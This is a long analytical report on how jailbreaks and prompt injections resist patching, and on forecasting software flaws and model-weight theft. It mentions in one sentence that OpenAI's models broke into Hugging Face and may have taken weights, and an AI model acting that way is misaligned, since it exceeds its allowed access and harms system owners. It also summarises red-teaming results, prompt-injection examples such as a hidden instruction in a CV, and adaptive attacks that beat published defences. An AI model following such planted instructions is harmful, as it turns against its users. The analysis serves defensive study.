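### Changing a line and changing a tendency

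To repair code, a programmer finds the faulty lines, changes them, and runs the program again on the old attack and on many ordinary inputs. The rest of the program stays the same. Apache could repair Log4j this way because the flaw came from one feature, though it took more than one attempt.

A flaw in a language model can't be fixed by correcting a faulty line, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, each of which can affect many different answers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that flaws in such models are often harder to identify precisely than flaws in code, because a model learns from data instead of following a programmer's logic. These flaws can still be easy to exploit.

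To repair a model, a developer collects examples of the attack, pairs them with the desired answers, and adjusts the model's weights until it gives those answers more often. This makes the bad behaviour less likely without necessarily removing it. A reworded attack may still work, and the model may start refusing harmless requests that resemble the attack. A quicker option is to add a *filter*, a second and usually smaller model that blocks suspicious requests or answers. But developers train filters on examples too, so a filter can have the same kind of gaps.

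It is also hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran more than 2,600 successful attacks, and many failed even against the model they had originally beaten. An attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row, so three failures after retraining prove little. To be 95% confident that one wording of one attack now works less than 1% of the time, a developer needs about 300 failures in a row, since 0.99^300 is about 5%, and other wordings need their own tests.

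### The cure for SQL injection

Programmers have faced a similar fault before. Many websites keep their data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Early websites often built these commands by pasting in a visitor's text. In *SQL injection*, an attacker types text that the database reads as part of the command, making it reveal or change other people's records.

The remedy is the *parameterised query*, in which the programmer sends the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database treats that text as data, whatever it contains, so the repair also works against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

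The same may not hold for prompt injection. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. The NCSC is the government body that advises on computer security.

Suppose a company asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The company intends its request as the instruction and the CV as data, but the model processes both as one sequence of tokens, as Schneier and Raghavan stressed. Nothing in the model keeps data separate from instructions the way a parameterised query does. Developers can train a model to give priority to its owner's words, or mark the untrusted part of the text. David C thinks that these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data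 on a technology that doesn't have one, and that developers may never stop prompt injection completely.

David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A *confused deputy* is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special powers on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they should assume that some tricks will succeed and limit the damage. Where the remaining risk is too high, they may have to do without the model.

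Even the cure for SQL injection took a long time to spread. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, and by David C's account it peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them. It is now rare on websites, but in 2023 criminals used an SQL injection flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from more than a thousand organisations. If prompt injection follows the same course, any cure would probably take a decade or more to spread.

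The argument about tokens shows that a guarantee is missing, but not how often attacks succeed. People can't separate instructions from data perfectly either, and banks still employ clerks whom a good liar might fool. If nearly every attack on a model failed, the missing guarantee might matter little in practice.

### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Researchers usually test such defences against fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used *adaptive attacks*, in which the attacker sees what fails, changes the attack and tries again. They ran automated search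 programs and held a contest with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Retrains the model on known injections | 96% |
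| Circuit Breakers | Retrains the model on known jailbreaks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The MetaSecAlign result is the most relevant to patching. Only 2% of the attacks on a standard list succeeded against the retrained model, but adaptive attacks in the same test setting succeeded 96% of the time. Retraining could therefore block almost every known attack and still do very little to stop a determined attacker.

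Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence at all. The success rates they report don't predict how often an ordinary criminal will succeed. They accept that filters are useful against careless attackers, and they point out that one kind of retraining has given real protection to image-recognition models. In that method, developers keep generating new attacks throughout training instead of using a fixed set. The protection extends only to the kinds of attack they generate.

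Leading companies combine several layers of protection and spend far more on them than most academic researchers can. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking filters didn't solve the problem, but public contests and professional testers provide better evidence on commercial models.

### What the contests measured

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest organised by the security firm Gray Swan, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. For a month from March 2025, almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 models break the rules of 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about one in 29, and every model failed repeatedly.

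The organisers then tried a selection of the best attacks on 19 models. With one attempt per job, the attacks succeeded against a given model in 20% to 60% of the jobs. With ten attempts per job, most models failed in nearly all of the jobs. Independent attempts would produce a similar result, since if each has a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.6^10, or 99.4%.

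Dziemian and colleagues ran a later Gray Swan contest with stricter rules. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The earlier contest had a similar overall rate, one in 29, but the tasks, models and rules had all changed, so comparing the two rates is a poor way to judge whether defences had improved.

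A rate of 0.5% sounds safe. But suppose an agent receives one hostile message a day, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works within a year is

1 − 0.995^365 ≈ 84%

At 8.5%, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight messages. For most users the real risk should be lower, because the contestants could see the conversation, knew which action they had to cause, and got immediate feedback. But the contestants also had to hide their attacks, which means that many victims of a real attack would not notice it, and breach counts can't include injections that nobody notices.

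Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. This is weaker evidence than the OpenBSD figures about whether flaws run out, because nobody was repairing the models during the contest and many successful attacks were small variations on one another. One template, with minor changes, worked against nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

Attacks that work on one company's model can also work on another's. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. A new attack on the best-defended model is therefore likely to threaten many developers at once, much as the Log4j flaw did, so a forecaster can't treat developers' risks as independent.

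Newer versions of a model can resist old attacks much better. The collected attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But the contestants had no chance to adapt their attacks to Gemini 3 Pro. Given what happened to MetaSecAlign, the drop is weak evidence that the risk from a skilled attacker fell by two-thirds.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

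Professional testers can measure how much work an attack takes, which is more useful than a success rate if the attacker can try as often as they like. AISI's testers look for *universal jailbreaks*, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. By December 2025 they had found one in every system they had tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but some systems had become much harder to jailbreak. An expert needed 10 minutes and an attack that was already public to get answers about biological misuse from one leading model. Getting them from another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new attack.

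A 40-fold increase in six months is the best evidence that developers can improve their protections quickly, but it comes from one team's comparison of two models on the subject that companies defend best. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

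Davies attributes the gains mainly to companies' investment in particular protections, and much less to models becoming more capable. In the 2025 contest data, a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to trick, but it can increase resistance on the subjects it cares about most by investing in protections for them.

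Seven hours is still not much, since an expert who charges $200 an hour could do the work for about $1,400, well within the $10,000 RAND allowed for its second-weakest class of attacker. The jailbreak also works more than once, so the attacker can split the cost with others.

In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. But a model that withstands one test may still be vulnerable. A few days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure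 Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026).

The differences between companies in how well their models resist jailbreaks are now larger than any general trend. A single "jailbreak rate for AI" would average models that can be broken for the price of a cheap phone with models that take specialists many hours to break. Attackers who only want a harmful answer can choose the weakest model.

### Separating instructions from data by design

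Retraining leaves some weaknesses in place, so Dziemian and colleagues call for defences in the system around the model. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It tries to keep data separate from instructions in an AI agent, much as a parameterised query does in a database.

Suppose a user asks an agent to read a plumber's email and put the appointment in the calendar. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the date, and adds it to the calendar. A second model reads the email and returns the date, but can do nothing else. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against human-written rules, such as never sending private files to an address that a stranger supplied.

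If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the second model may well be fooled, but it can't forward anything, and the program has no forwarding step. This protection works even if neither model detects the attack.

CaMeL makes an agent somewhat less useful. In the designers' tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, an agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL's protection and 84% without it, so it lost about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise do. Many companies would accept this for an agent that handles payments, but perhaps not for one that only sorts newsletters.

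CaMeL also leaves some attacks open. The plumber can still supply a false date, because the agent is supposed to take the date from the email. If the user tells the agent to do whatever the email asks, nobody can write the program before reading the email. And CaMeL doesn't address jailbreaks, in which the user's own request is the attack.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on using the design in companies, compares it with *sandboxing*, which restricts a program to certain parts of a computer or network. A sandbox that lets an agent send email can't distinguish a proper message from one that carries stolen data, whereas CaMeL can check where the contents came from. The paper also finds that the cut-down version of Python used for the agent's programs still has features that make it difficult to prove how information will flow, so it recommends a simpler language made for security.

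Such weaknesses are in code and rules that people wrote, so programmers can find and patch them. The more companies adopt designs like CaMeL, the more prompt injection becomes like an ordinary software problem, and the better the software record is as a guide to it. A company can get part of the benefit by following a rule that David C takes from an online discussion, that a model reading a stranger's text should have no more power than that stranger. The history of SQL injection suggests that many companies will adopt neither the designs nor the rule until they have suffered losses.

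### One repair for every user

A company that hosts its own model can change the model or its filters for every user at once, as it can with the rest of its service, so patch latency almost disappears. The company can also switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

According to CNAS (2026), a US think tank, US officials heard within days of the launch that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and apparently got information useful for cyberattacks. CNAS says that when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Willison (2026), who was running a script to record when this happened, lost access at 6:59 pm Pacific time on 12 June. Anthropic restored the model worldwide on 1 July (Bove 2026,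 *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The repair was a new filter. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), a summary of news reports, it blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the reported jailbreak. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. Anthropic had called the jailbreak narrow, and said that other models could already do what it made possible and that defenders did the same things every day. If that is right, the filter will almost unavoidably reject some harmless requests, because it has to block requests that look like a defender's normal work.

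A filter with a small error rate can still block many harmless requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter stops 99% of those but also blocks 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it stops 99 malicious ones and 9,999 harmless ones. Code patches rarely have this side effect. For example, a database that uses parameterised queries can still accept customers' unusual names.

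Hosting also prevents attackers from working backwards from a repair as they do from a software patch, because they never see the weights and can only send requests and look for changes. The developer may also detect an attack before it succeeds. An attack that works 0.5% of the time fails about 199 times for every success, and those failures can leave traces in the developer's logs. David C recommends that companies look for failed actions by their own agents for the same reason.

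A careful attacker can make this harder by spreading attempts over many accounts, as the firms that Anthropic accused of distillation did. Someone planning a prompt injection can also practise on their own account, where the traffic may look like a customer testing a product. The developer wouldn't see an attacker practising on an open-weight model, but the results for Qwen3 VL suggest such practice doesn't help much against the best-defended models.

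### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer can't patch every copy of a model once its weights have been published or stolen. AISI notes that users of an open-weight model can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off any filters, and that the developer can't patch a jailbreak in copies it doesn't host. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, a new open-weight model from the developer Reflection, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Those figures describe the model as Reflection released it, and users who want harmful answers have good reason to modify it.

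The person running the model is the victim of a prompt injection and wants the repair, whereas someone who runs the model to jailbreak it will keep the old version. Reflection can fix prompt injection flaws by publishing a better version and waiting for users to install it, as Apache did with Log4j. Patch latency for these flaws in an open-weight model should then resemble patch latency for other free software.

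Before release, developers can leave certain harmful material out of the training data. AISI describes early evidence that this can stop a model from learning a dangerous skill while it keeps harmless ones, though it is unclear how well this works in practice. Otherwise, protections on closed models mostly help only until an open-weight model has the same abilities, which Lbath and colleagues estimate takes about eight months.

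### Reporting flaws in models

Software makers learn of many flaws from outsiders, who usually keep quiet for an agreed period while the maker prepares a fix. The NCSC and AISI think that rewarding outsiders for reporting ways round a model's safeguards could help in the same way, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

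Barton-Cooper and Gleave also found large gaps among the leading developers. In August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both required researchers reporting jailbreaks that involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to join a programme and sign an agreement not to disclose their findings. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply.

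Google says it made the exclusion because such problems need long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable 5 filter supports them for known attacks, since Anthropic had it working within weeks. Nasr and colleagues' tests of filters support Google's view that a quick fix is seldom complete. Reports are still worth acting on, because even an incomplete fix can force the next attacker to spend hours instead of minutes.

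The CVE system is poorly suited to flaws in models. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues point out in *Mind the Gap* that it was designed for publicly available software, in which other people can inspect the faulty part. Companies keep their models and training data secret, so outsiders often can't reproduce a flaw or confirm that it is gone. Many flaws also affect almost any model of a certain kind, so it is unclear who should fix them. Of the nine collections of AI incidents the paper compares, five relied on public material such as research papers and news stories, and only three took direct reports.

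The usual practice of keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed is hard to apply to AI models for the same reason. When a software maker has fixed a flaw, researchers can publish the details and expect the danger to fall as users install the patch. But a jailbreak that one developer has fixed may still work on other companies' models, and on open-weight copies that nobody will ever fix. Publishing it could remain dangerous indefinitely, while keeping it secret permanently would leave other developers and forecasters uninformed.

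There is no agreed way to grade a jailbreak either, as Anthropic noted when it proposed a scale for cyber jailbreaks after the Fable 5 episode. According to Quartz (2026), the scale grades a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, how broad that gain is, how easily the attacker can turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover the jailbreak. Anthropic applied the scale to the Log4j flaw, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. A model that found the flaw before its disclosure would have greatly increased attackers' capability, but one that finds it now adds nothing, because existing tools can already find it.

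That is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it would produce misleading statistics. The Log4j flaw has kept its severity score of 10.0 since 2021, whereas a jailbreak's score would fall each year as other models became more capable. The number of jailbreaks rated severe could therefore fall even if models were as easy to trick as before.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to receive reports, grade them consistently, warn every affected developer, and publish how many jailbreaks each model has had and how long the fixes took. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a first piece of this system, which sends reports to the centre that has coordinated software fixes since 1988. Until somebody publishes such figures, nobody can calculate a patch latency or a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks, so forecasters will have to rely on contest results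 and a few measurements of experts' time.

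## Turning the record into a forecast

Nobody has enough data on jailbreaks to test a forecast of them properly. For ordinary software, forecasters have published predictions precise enough to test, and some turned out wrong. The accuracy of those predictions helps show how far to trust a similar prediction about AI developers.

### Counting next year's flaws

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of people who deal with cyber attacks, forecasts the number of new CVEs each year. FIRST (2025) predicted 45,505 for 2025, with a range of 41,000 to 50,000. The total was 49,972, just below the top of the range, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026).

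After this near miss, the forecasters changed their method. The old range extended about 10% either side of the central figure. The new model uses past CVE totals, allows for a change in publication patterns in 2017–18, and is meant to estimate the range of plausible totals, not just the best guess. In February, FIRST (2026) forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673.

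The ends of that interval are almost exactly half and twice the median, which suggests a log-normal curve. That curve would put the chance of more than 100,000 CVEs at about 10%. Éireann Leverett, who leads the forecasting team, told Computer Weekly that there was a 10% chance of more than 118,000, which is about the upper end of the interval. A 90% interval would normally leave only a 5% chance of exceeding its upper end.

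By mid-November the count was close to 100,000 on both tallies Cornelißen gives. At October's pace of nearly 17,000 a month, it will rise above FIRST's interval between about 15 and 20 December. For the count to stay within the interval, the pace would have to fall by between a quarter and a third.

FIRST's forecast looked very accurate in spring. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, counted 20,293 CVEs from January to April, close to a third of FIRST's median for the year (19,809). Gamblin, a member of the forecasting team, was still worried because the count was 46% above the prediction of a separate month-by-month model, which implied only 43,757 CVEs for the year. Most of the excess came from two organisations that had begun cataloguing more flaws. GitHub went from 785 CVEs in the same months of 2025 to 4,313, partly by assigning CVE numbers to flaws it had already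 published under its own labels. VulnCheck went from 26 to 837.

Gamblin then retrained a model on data up to April and got a new forecast of 65,632 CVEs for the year, warning that this assumed no further change in how CVEs were published. The new model predicted 5,784 CVEs for October, about a third of the number that Lbath and colleagues later counted. In June, FIRST updated its own forecast to roughly 66,000, as described in APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The year's total passed that forecast in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026).

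Four more months of data barely helped because AI-assisted searching had not yet affected the total much. The wider interval helped much more. With the old 10% margin, FIRST's upper limit for 2026 would have been about 65,000, and the forecast would have failed three months earlier.

A cruder method, which assumes that last year's growth rate will repeat, did better on CISA's list of exploited flaws. The list grew by 30% in one year, and *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that it grew by 37% in the next, so the method's forecast would have been about 5% too low. For CVEs, which had grown by about 20% before they doubled, the forecast would have been about 40% too low. This comparison covers only one year, and CISA's list depends on what CISA notices. But it suggests that a forecaster should extrapolate the count closest to the harm,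 since the number of flaws people find can double without attacks doubling.

### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had exploited one, so defenders want to know which flaws matter. FIRST runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will use a CVE within the next 30 days. It learns from past attacks and from signs such as whether anyone has published exploit code.

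FIRST tested the scores from 1 October 2023 against the attacks that its data providers saw over the following 30 days. Of 139,473 CVEs, attackers used 3,852, or 2.8%. The table compares two rules for choosing which flaws to fix:

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Share of these that attackers used | Share of all attacked flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSS score of 10% or more | 3,735 | 65% | 63% |
| Severity score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 4% | 82% |

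A flaw that EPSS flagged was more than 20 times as likely to be attacked as an average one. This success counts against the view that adaptable attackers make statistical forecasting in security impossible. However, the test used an older version of EPSS and came well before the flood of 2026.

EPSS has advantages that a forecaster of weight theft lacks. It has thousands of new results to learn from every month, and attackers who use a flaw one month often use it again the next. It also predicts whether attackers will use a flaw against anyone, which is much easier than predicting an attack on one company. Flaws without a CVE number get no score, so EPSS doesn't cover the secret zero-days that spies might use.

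Gamblin used the same 10% threshold and CISA's list to judge whether the extra CVEs would create more work for defenders. Of 10,800 flaws GitHub and VulnCheck were expected to publish from May to December, only 69 would need immediate action. That is reassuring for a typical organisation, but in the 2023 test the threshold missed more than a third of the flaws that attackers used.

### What a clean record allows

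A forecaster who wants to estimate the yearly chance that someone steals a leading closed model's weights from its developer could count five leading developers over four years, or 20 company-years. The five and the four are illustrative, because people could reasonably disagree about which developers to include and when to start. Those 20 company-years include no confirmed thefts. This count excludes NovelAI, which wasn't a leading developer, and the copies that Meta and Mistral lost, which outsiders had been holding.

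A clean record doesn't mean there is no risk. The highest yearly rate, p, that is still reasonably compatible with n clean company-years is the one that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no theft:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 20 company-years it gives an upper bound of 15% a year (13.9% without the approximation). Over five years, a yearly risk of 15% compounds to 1 − 0.85^5, or about 56%. If nobody has stolen a leading model's weights, as far as is known, the chance that a given developer will lose them within five years could still be anywhere from almost zero to about 56%.

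To get a central estimate, the forecaster needs some starting belief about the rate. The simplest choice, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before looking at the record. After n clean company-years, the chance that the next m will also be clean is then

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With n = 20, the chance of a theft from one developer is 1/22 (4.5%) in the next year and 5/26 (19%) in the next five years. For five developers over five years, the chance of at least one theft is 25/46 (54%). These figures are probably too high if weight theft is rare, because Laplace's method initially assumes that a theft rate of 90% is as likely as a rate of 1%.

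They also assume that every theft becomes known. If only half do, the true rate is twice the visible one, which doubles the upper bound to 30% a year and the central estimate to 9%. The half is illustrative, but Dan Geer made a similar assumption in a 2019 column for USENIX, an association of computing professionals. When estimating how many exploits attackers produce, he assumed "for the sake of argument" that half never come to public attention.

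If s is the share of thefts that become known, the bound is 3/(n × s). With 20 company-years and s = 10%, the rate in an earlier invented example about core secrets, the bound is 150%, so a clean record rules out nothing. The same is true for any s below about 15%, where the bound exceeds 100%.

The upper bound also depends on how the forecaster classifies one disputed case. If Mistral counts as a leading developer and its customer's leak counts as a theft, the record contains one event, and the upper bound without the approximation rises from 14% to 22%.

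### An estimate from espionage

Another way to estimate the risk is to look at how often spies have got into secret projects. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, does this for *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario of how AI might develop. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of employees with important access at a leading US developer are leaking to China, roughly the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Dean also assumes that around 1,000 employees could work with the weights in late 2024.

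On those figures, the developer has about five spies. Suppose each has a 2% chance in a year of getting a complete copy of the weights out. This number is purely illustrative. The yearly chance of a theft is then

1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.02)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

This is very close to the 9% estimated from the clean record when half of thefts are assumed to be hidden, but the agreement means little because it depends on the 2% guess. The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its ranges are also illustrative, although in Dean's scenario the share of spies peaks at 1% and the number of people with important access eventually falls to around 100.

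| Assumption | Low value | Yearly chance | High value | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | 100 | 1% | 2,000 | 18% |
| Share who are spies | 0.1% | 2% | 1% | 18% |
| Each spy's chance of getting the weights out | 0.2% | 1% | 20% | 63% |

The last assumption affects the estimate most, because we have so little evidence to narrow it down. Manhattan Project spies passed on designs and knowledge, which someone can memorise or write on a few sheets of paper. The weights are far too large to steal that way, so a spy's chances depend on the developer's controls on copying. The estimate also leaves out hackers who get in without an insider, so it will be too low if its other inputs are right.

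A forecaster can use the clean record, 20 company-years with no known theft, to test the extreme values for yearly risk. If the risk were 63% and half of thefts became known, the chance of such a record would be about 1 in 1,900, so the forecaster could reject that value. If only a tenth became known, the chance would be 27%, too high to reject it. At a yearly risk of 9.5%, with half of thefts becoming known, the chance would be 38%, so a clean record would be unsurprising.

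So 9% a year is a reasonable working estimate, or about 38% over five years if the risk stays the same. A single developer could get a better estimate for itself by counting the employees who can access its model weights and asking testers to try to steal the weights.

### Adjusting for change

The risk is unlikely to stay the same. If weights were worth much less to a spy in 2023 than in 2026, the early years are weaker evidence of today's risk. To allow for this, a forecaster could count the four years as a quarter, a half, three quarters and the whole of a year. Five developers then have 12.5 company-years instead of 20, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 24%.

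Changes still to come need a separate adjustment. One method is to multiply the odds of a theft by a factor for each change, as Yudkowsky's Coral did with the odds of success. A 9% chance is odds of 9 to 91. All the factors below are illustrative:

| Case | Stronger attackers | More valuable target | Stronger defenders | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | × 2 | × 1.5 | × 0.5 | 13% |
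| Attackers gain most | × 3 | × 2 | × 0.8 | 32% |
| Defenders gain most | × 1.2 | × 1.2 | × 0.2 | 3% |

The software record helps somewhat in choosing the factor for attackers, which would be about 2 if based on newly published flaws and about 1.4 if based on exploited flaws. The factor for defenders depends more on what the developer does. In the espionage estimate, for example, cutting the number of people with access from 1,000 to 100 reduces insider risk almost tenfold.

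Forecasters who have already discounted 2023 because weights were less valuable that year should use the middle column only for further increases in value, so that they don't count the same change twice. The resulting range, from 3% to 32%, is wide, but that seems justified. FIRST allowed for a factor of two either way in a series with tens of thousands of events a year, and even that may still turn out to be too little.

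### When the mathematics moves

Some changes affect things that past statistics treated as fixed. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics itself, they have always been there. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat and the weaknesses did not affect the US government's new *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not publish their methods.

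Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main kinds of public-key cryptography now in use. British officials confirmed the discovery but saw no immediate threat.

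Breach statistics contain almost no information about the risk that the mathematics behind encryption will fail, because for decades attackers have usually gone round strong encryption by stealing passwords and keys or exploiting the software that uses them. A forecaster working from those cases would naturally leave this risk out, but the rule of three gives a reason to include it. RSA's inventors made it public in 1977, and 49 years without a practical attack on it at full strength give a very loose but nonzero upper bound of about 6% a year (three divided by 49).

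For a single developer, the discovery may not change the forecast much. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a state can use such a weakness before the developer has replaced its cryptography, and a one in five chance that the state then gets the weights. That adds one percentage point to the 9%. But the same attack might work on every developer. If five developers each face an independent 9% risk, the chance that all five lose their weights in the same year is about 1 in 170,000. If the shared weakness would expose all five at once, the chance is about 1 in 100.

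It could also change how past years should be counted. The National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If a spy recorded an encrypted copy of a model's weights on its way between data centres in 2025 and decrypted it in 2027, one of the clean company-years in the record would have contained the start of a theft. The model might be worth little by then, because open-weight models would probably have caught up with it, but recorded research secrets could still be useful.

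Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own cryptography over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. The faster schedule shortens the period of risk for new data but can't protect data already recorded.

Forecasters should not treat the replacement as permanently safe either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The model also found a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither result affected systems in use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that readiness now depends on being able to change algorithms quickly rather than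 on trusting any one of them.

### Forecasts that other people have made

Few people have published forecasts of weight theft, and hardly any of those forecasts have reached their deadlines. One that has is *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), on Metaculus, a website that combines the probabilities its users submit. In it, 57 people forecast whether a leak or hack would release the weights of OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, by the start of 2023. The median forecast was 1%, and no such release happened.

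About two months after the question closed, somebody leaked the weights of LLaMA, another Meta model. The forecasters had been right about OPT-175B, but one correct "no" is very weak evidence that 1% was the right probability, since a 10% chance would also have produced a "no" nine times out of ten.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By September, 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"…* (2026) gave a combined 7% chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the models had also taken OpenAI weights. The espionage estimate does not cover theft by the AI itself.

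The question counts only confirmed thefts as a "yes", so a theft that stays secret will count as a "no". The right comparison for forecasts of this kind is the 4.5% for thefts that become known, not the 9% for all thefts. These forecasts also cover different periods and numbers of companies, which can easily matter more than any disagreement about the risk.

Other forecasts draw on very few people. *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, a question on a play-money betting market, stood at 50% for the period before 2030, but hardly anyone had traded on it, and 50% is a common starting price. If that figure were right, the chance of theft by anyone would be even higher, because a yes requires a Russian actor to steal weights and somebody to say so publicly. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* includes a question much closer to the worked example, on whether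 anybody will steal or leak a frontier developer's weights before 2030, but it had attracted only six forecasters.

Dean made a bolder prediction in April 2025, in a scenario where China steals the leading US model's weights in early 2027. We can soon check whether this happens. Dean drew partly on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, where security professionals strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030. People who attend such workshops may be more worried than other security professionals, and a scenario describes one possible future without giving its probability. If early 2027 passes without a known theft, that will be some evidence against Dean's timing but very little against the general concern.

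Under Dean's definitions, a developer reaches a given security level if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of the matching strength who tries to steal the weights within two months. An attacker who made six independent attempts in a year would have a 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%, chance of succeeding at least once. A developer could therefore meet the standard and still face a higher yearly risk than the 9% in the worked forecast.

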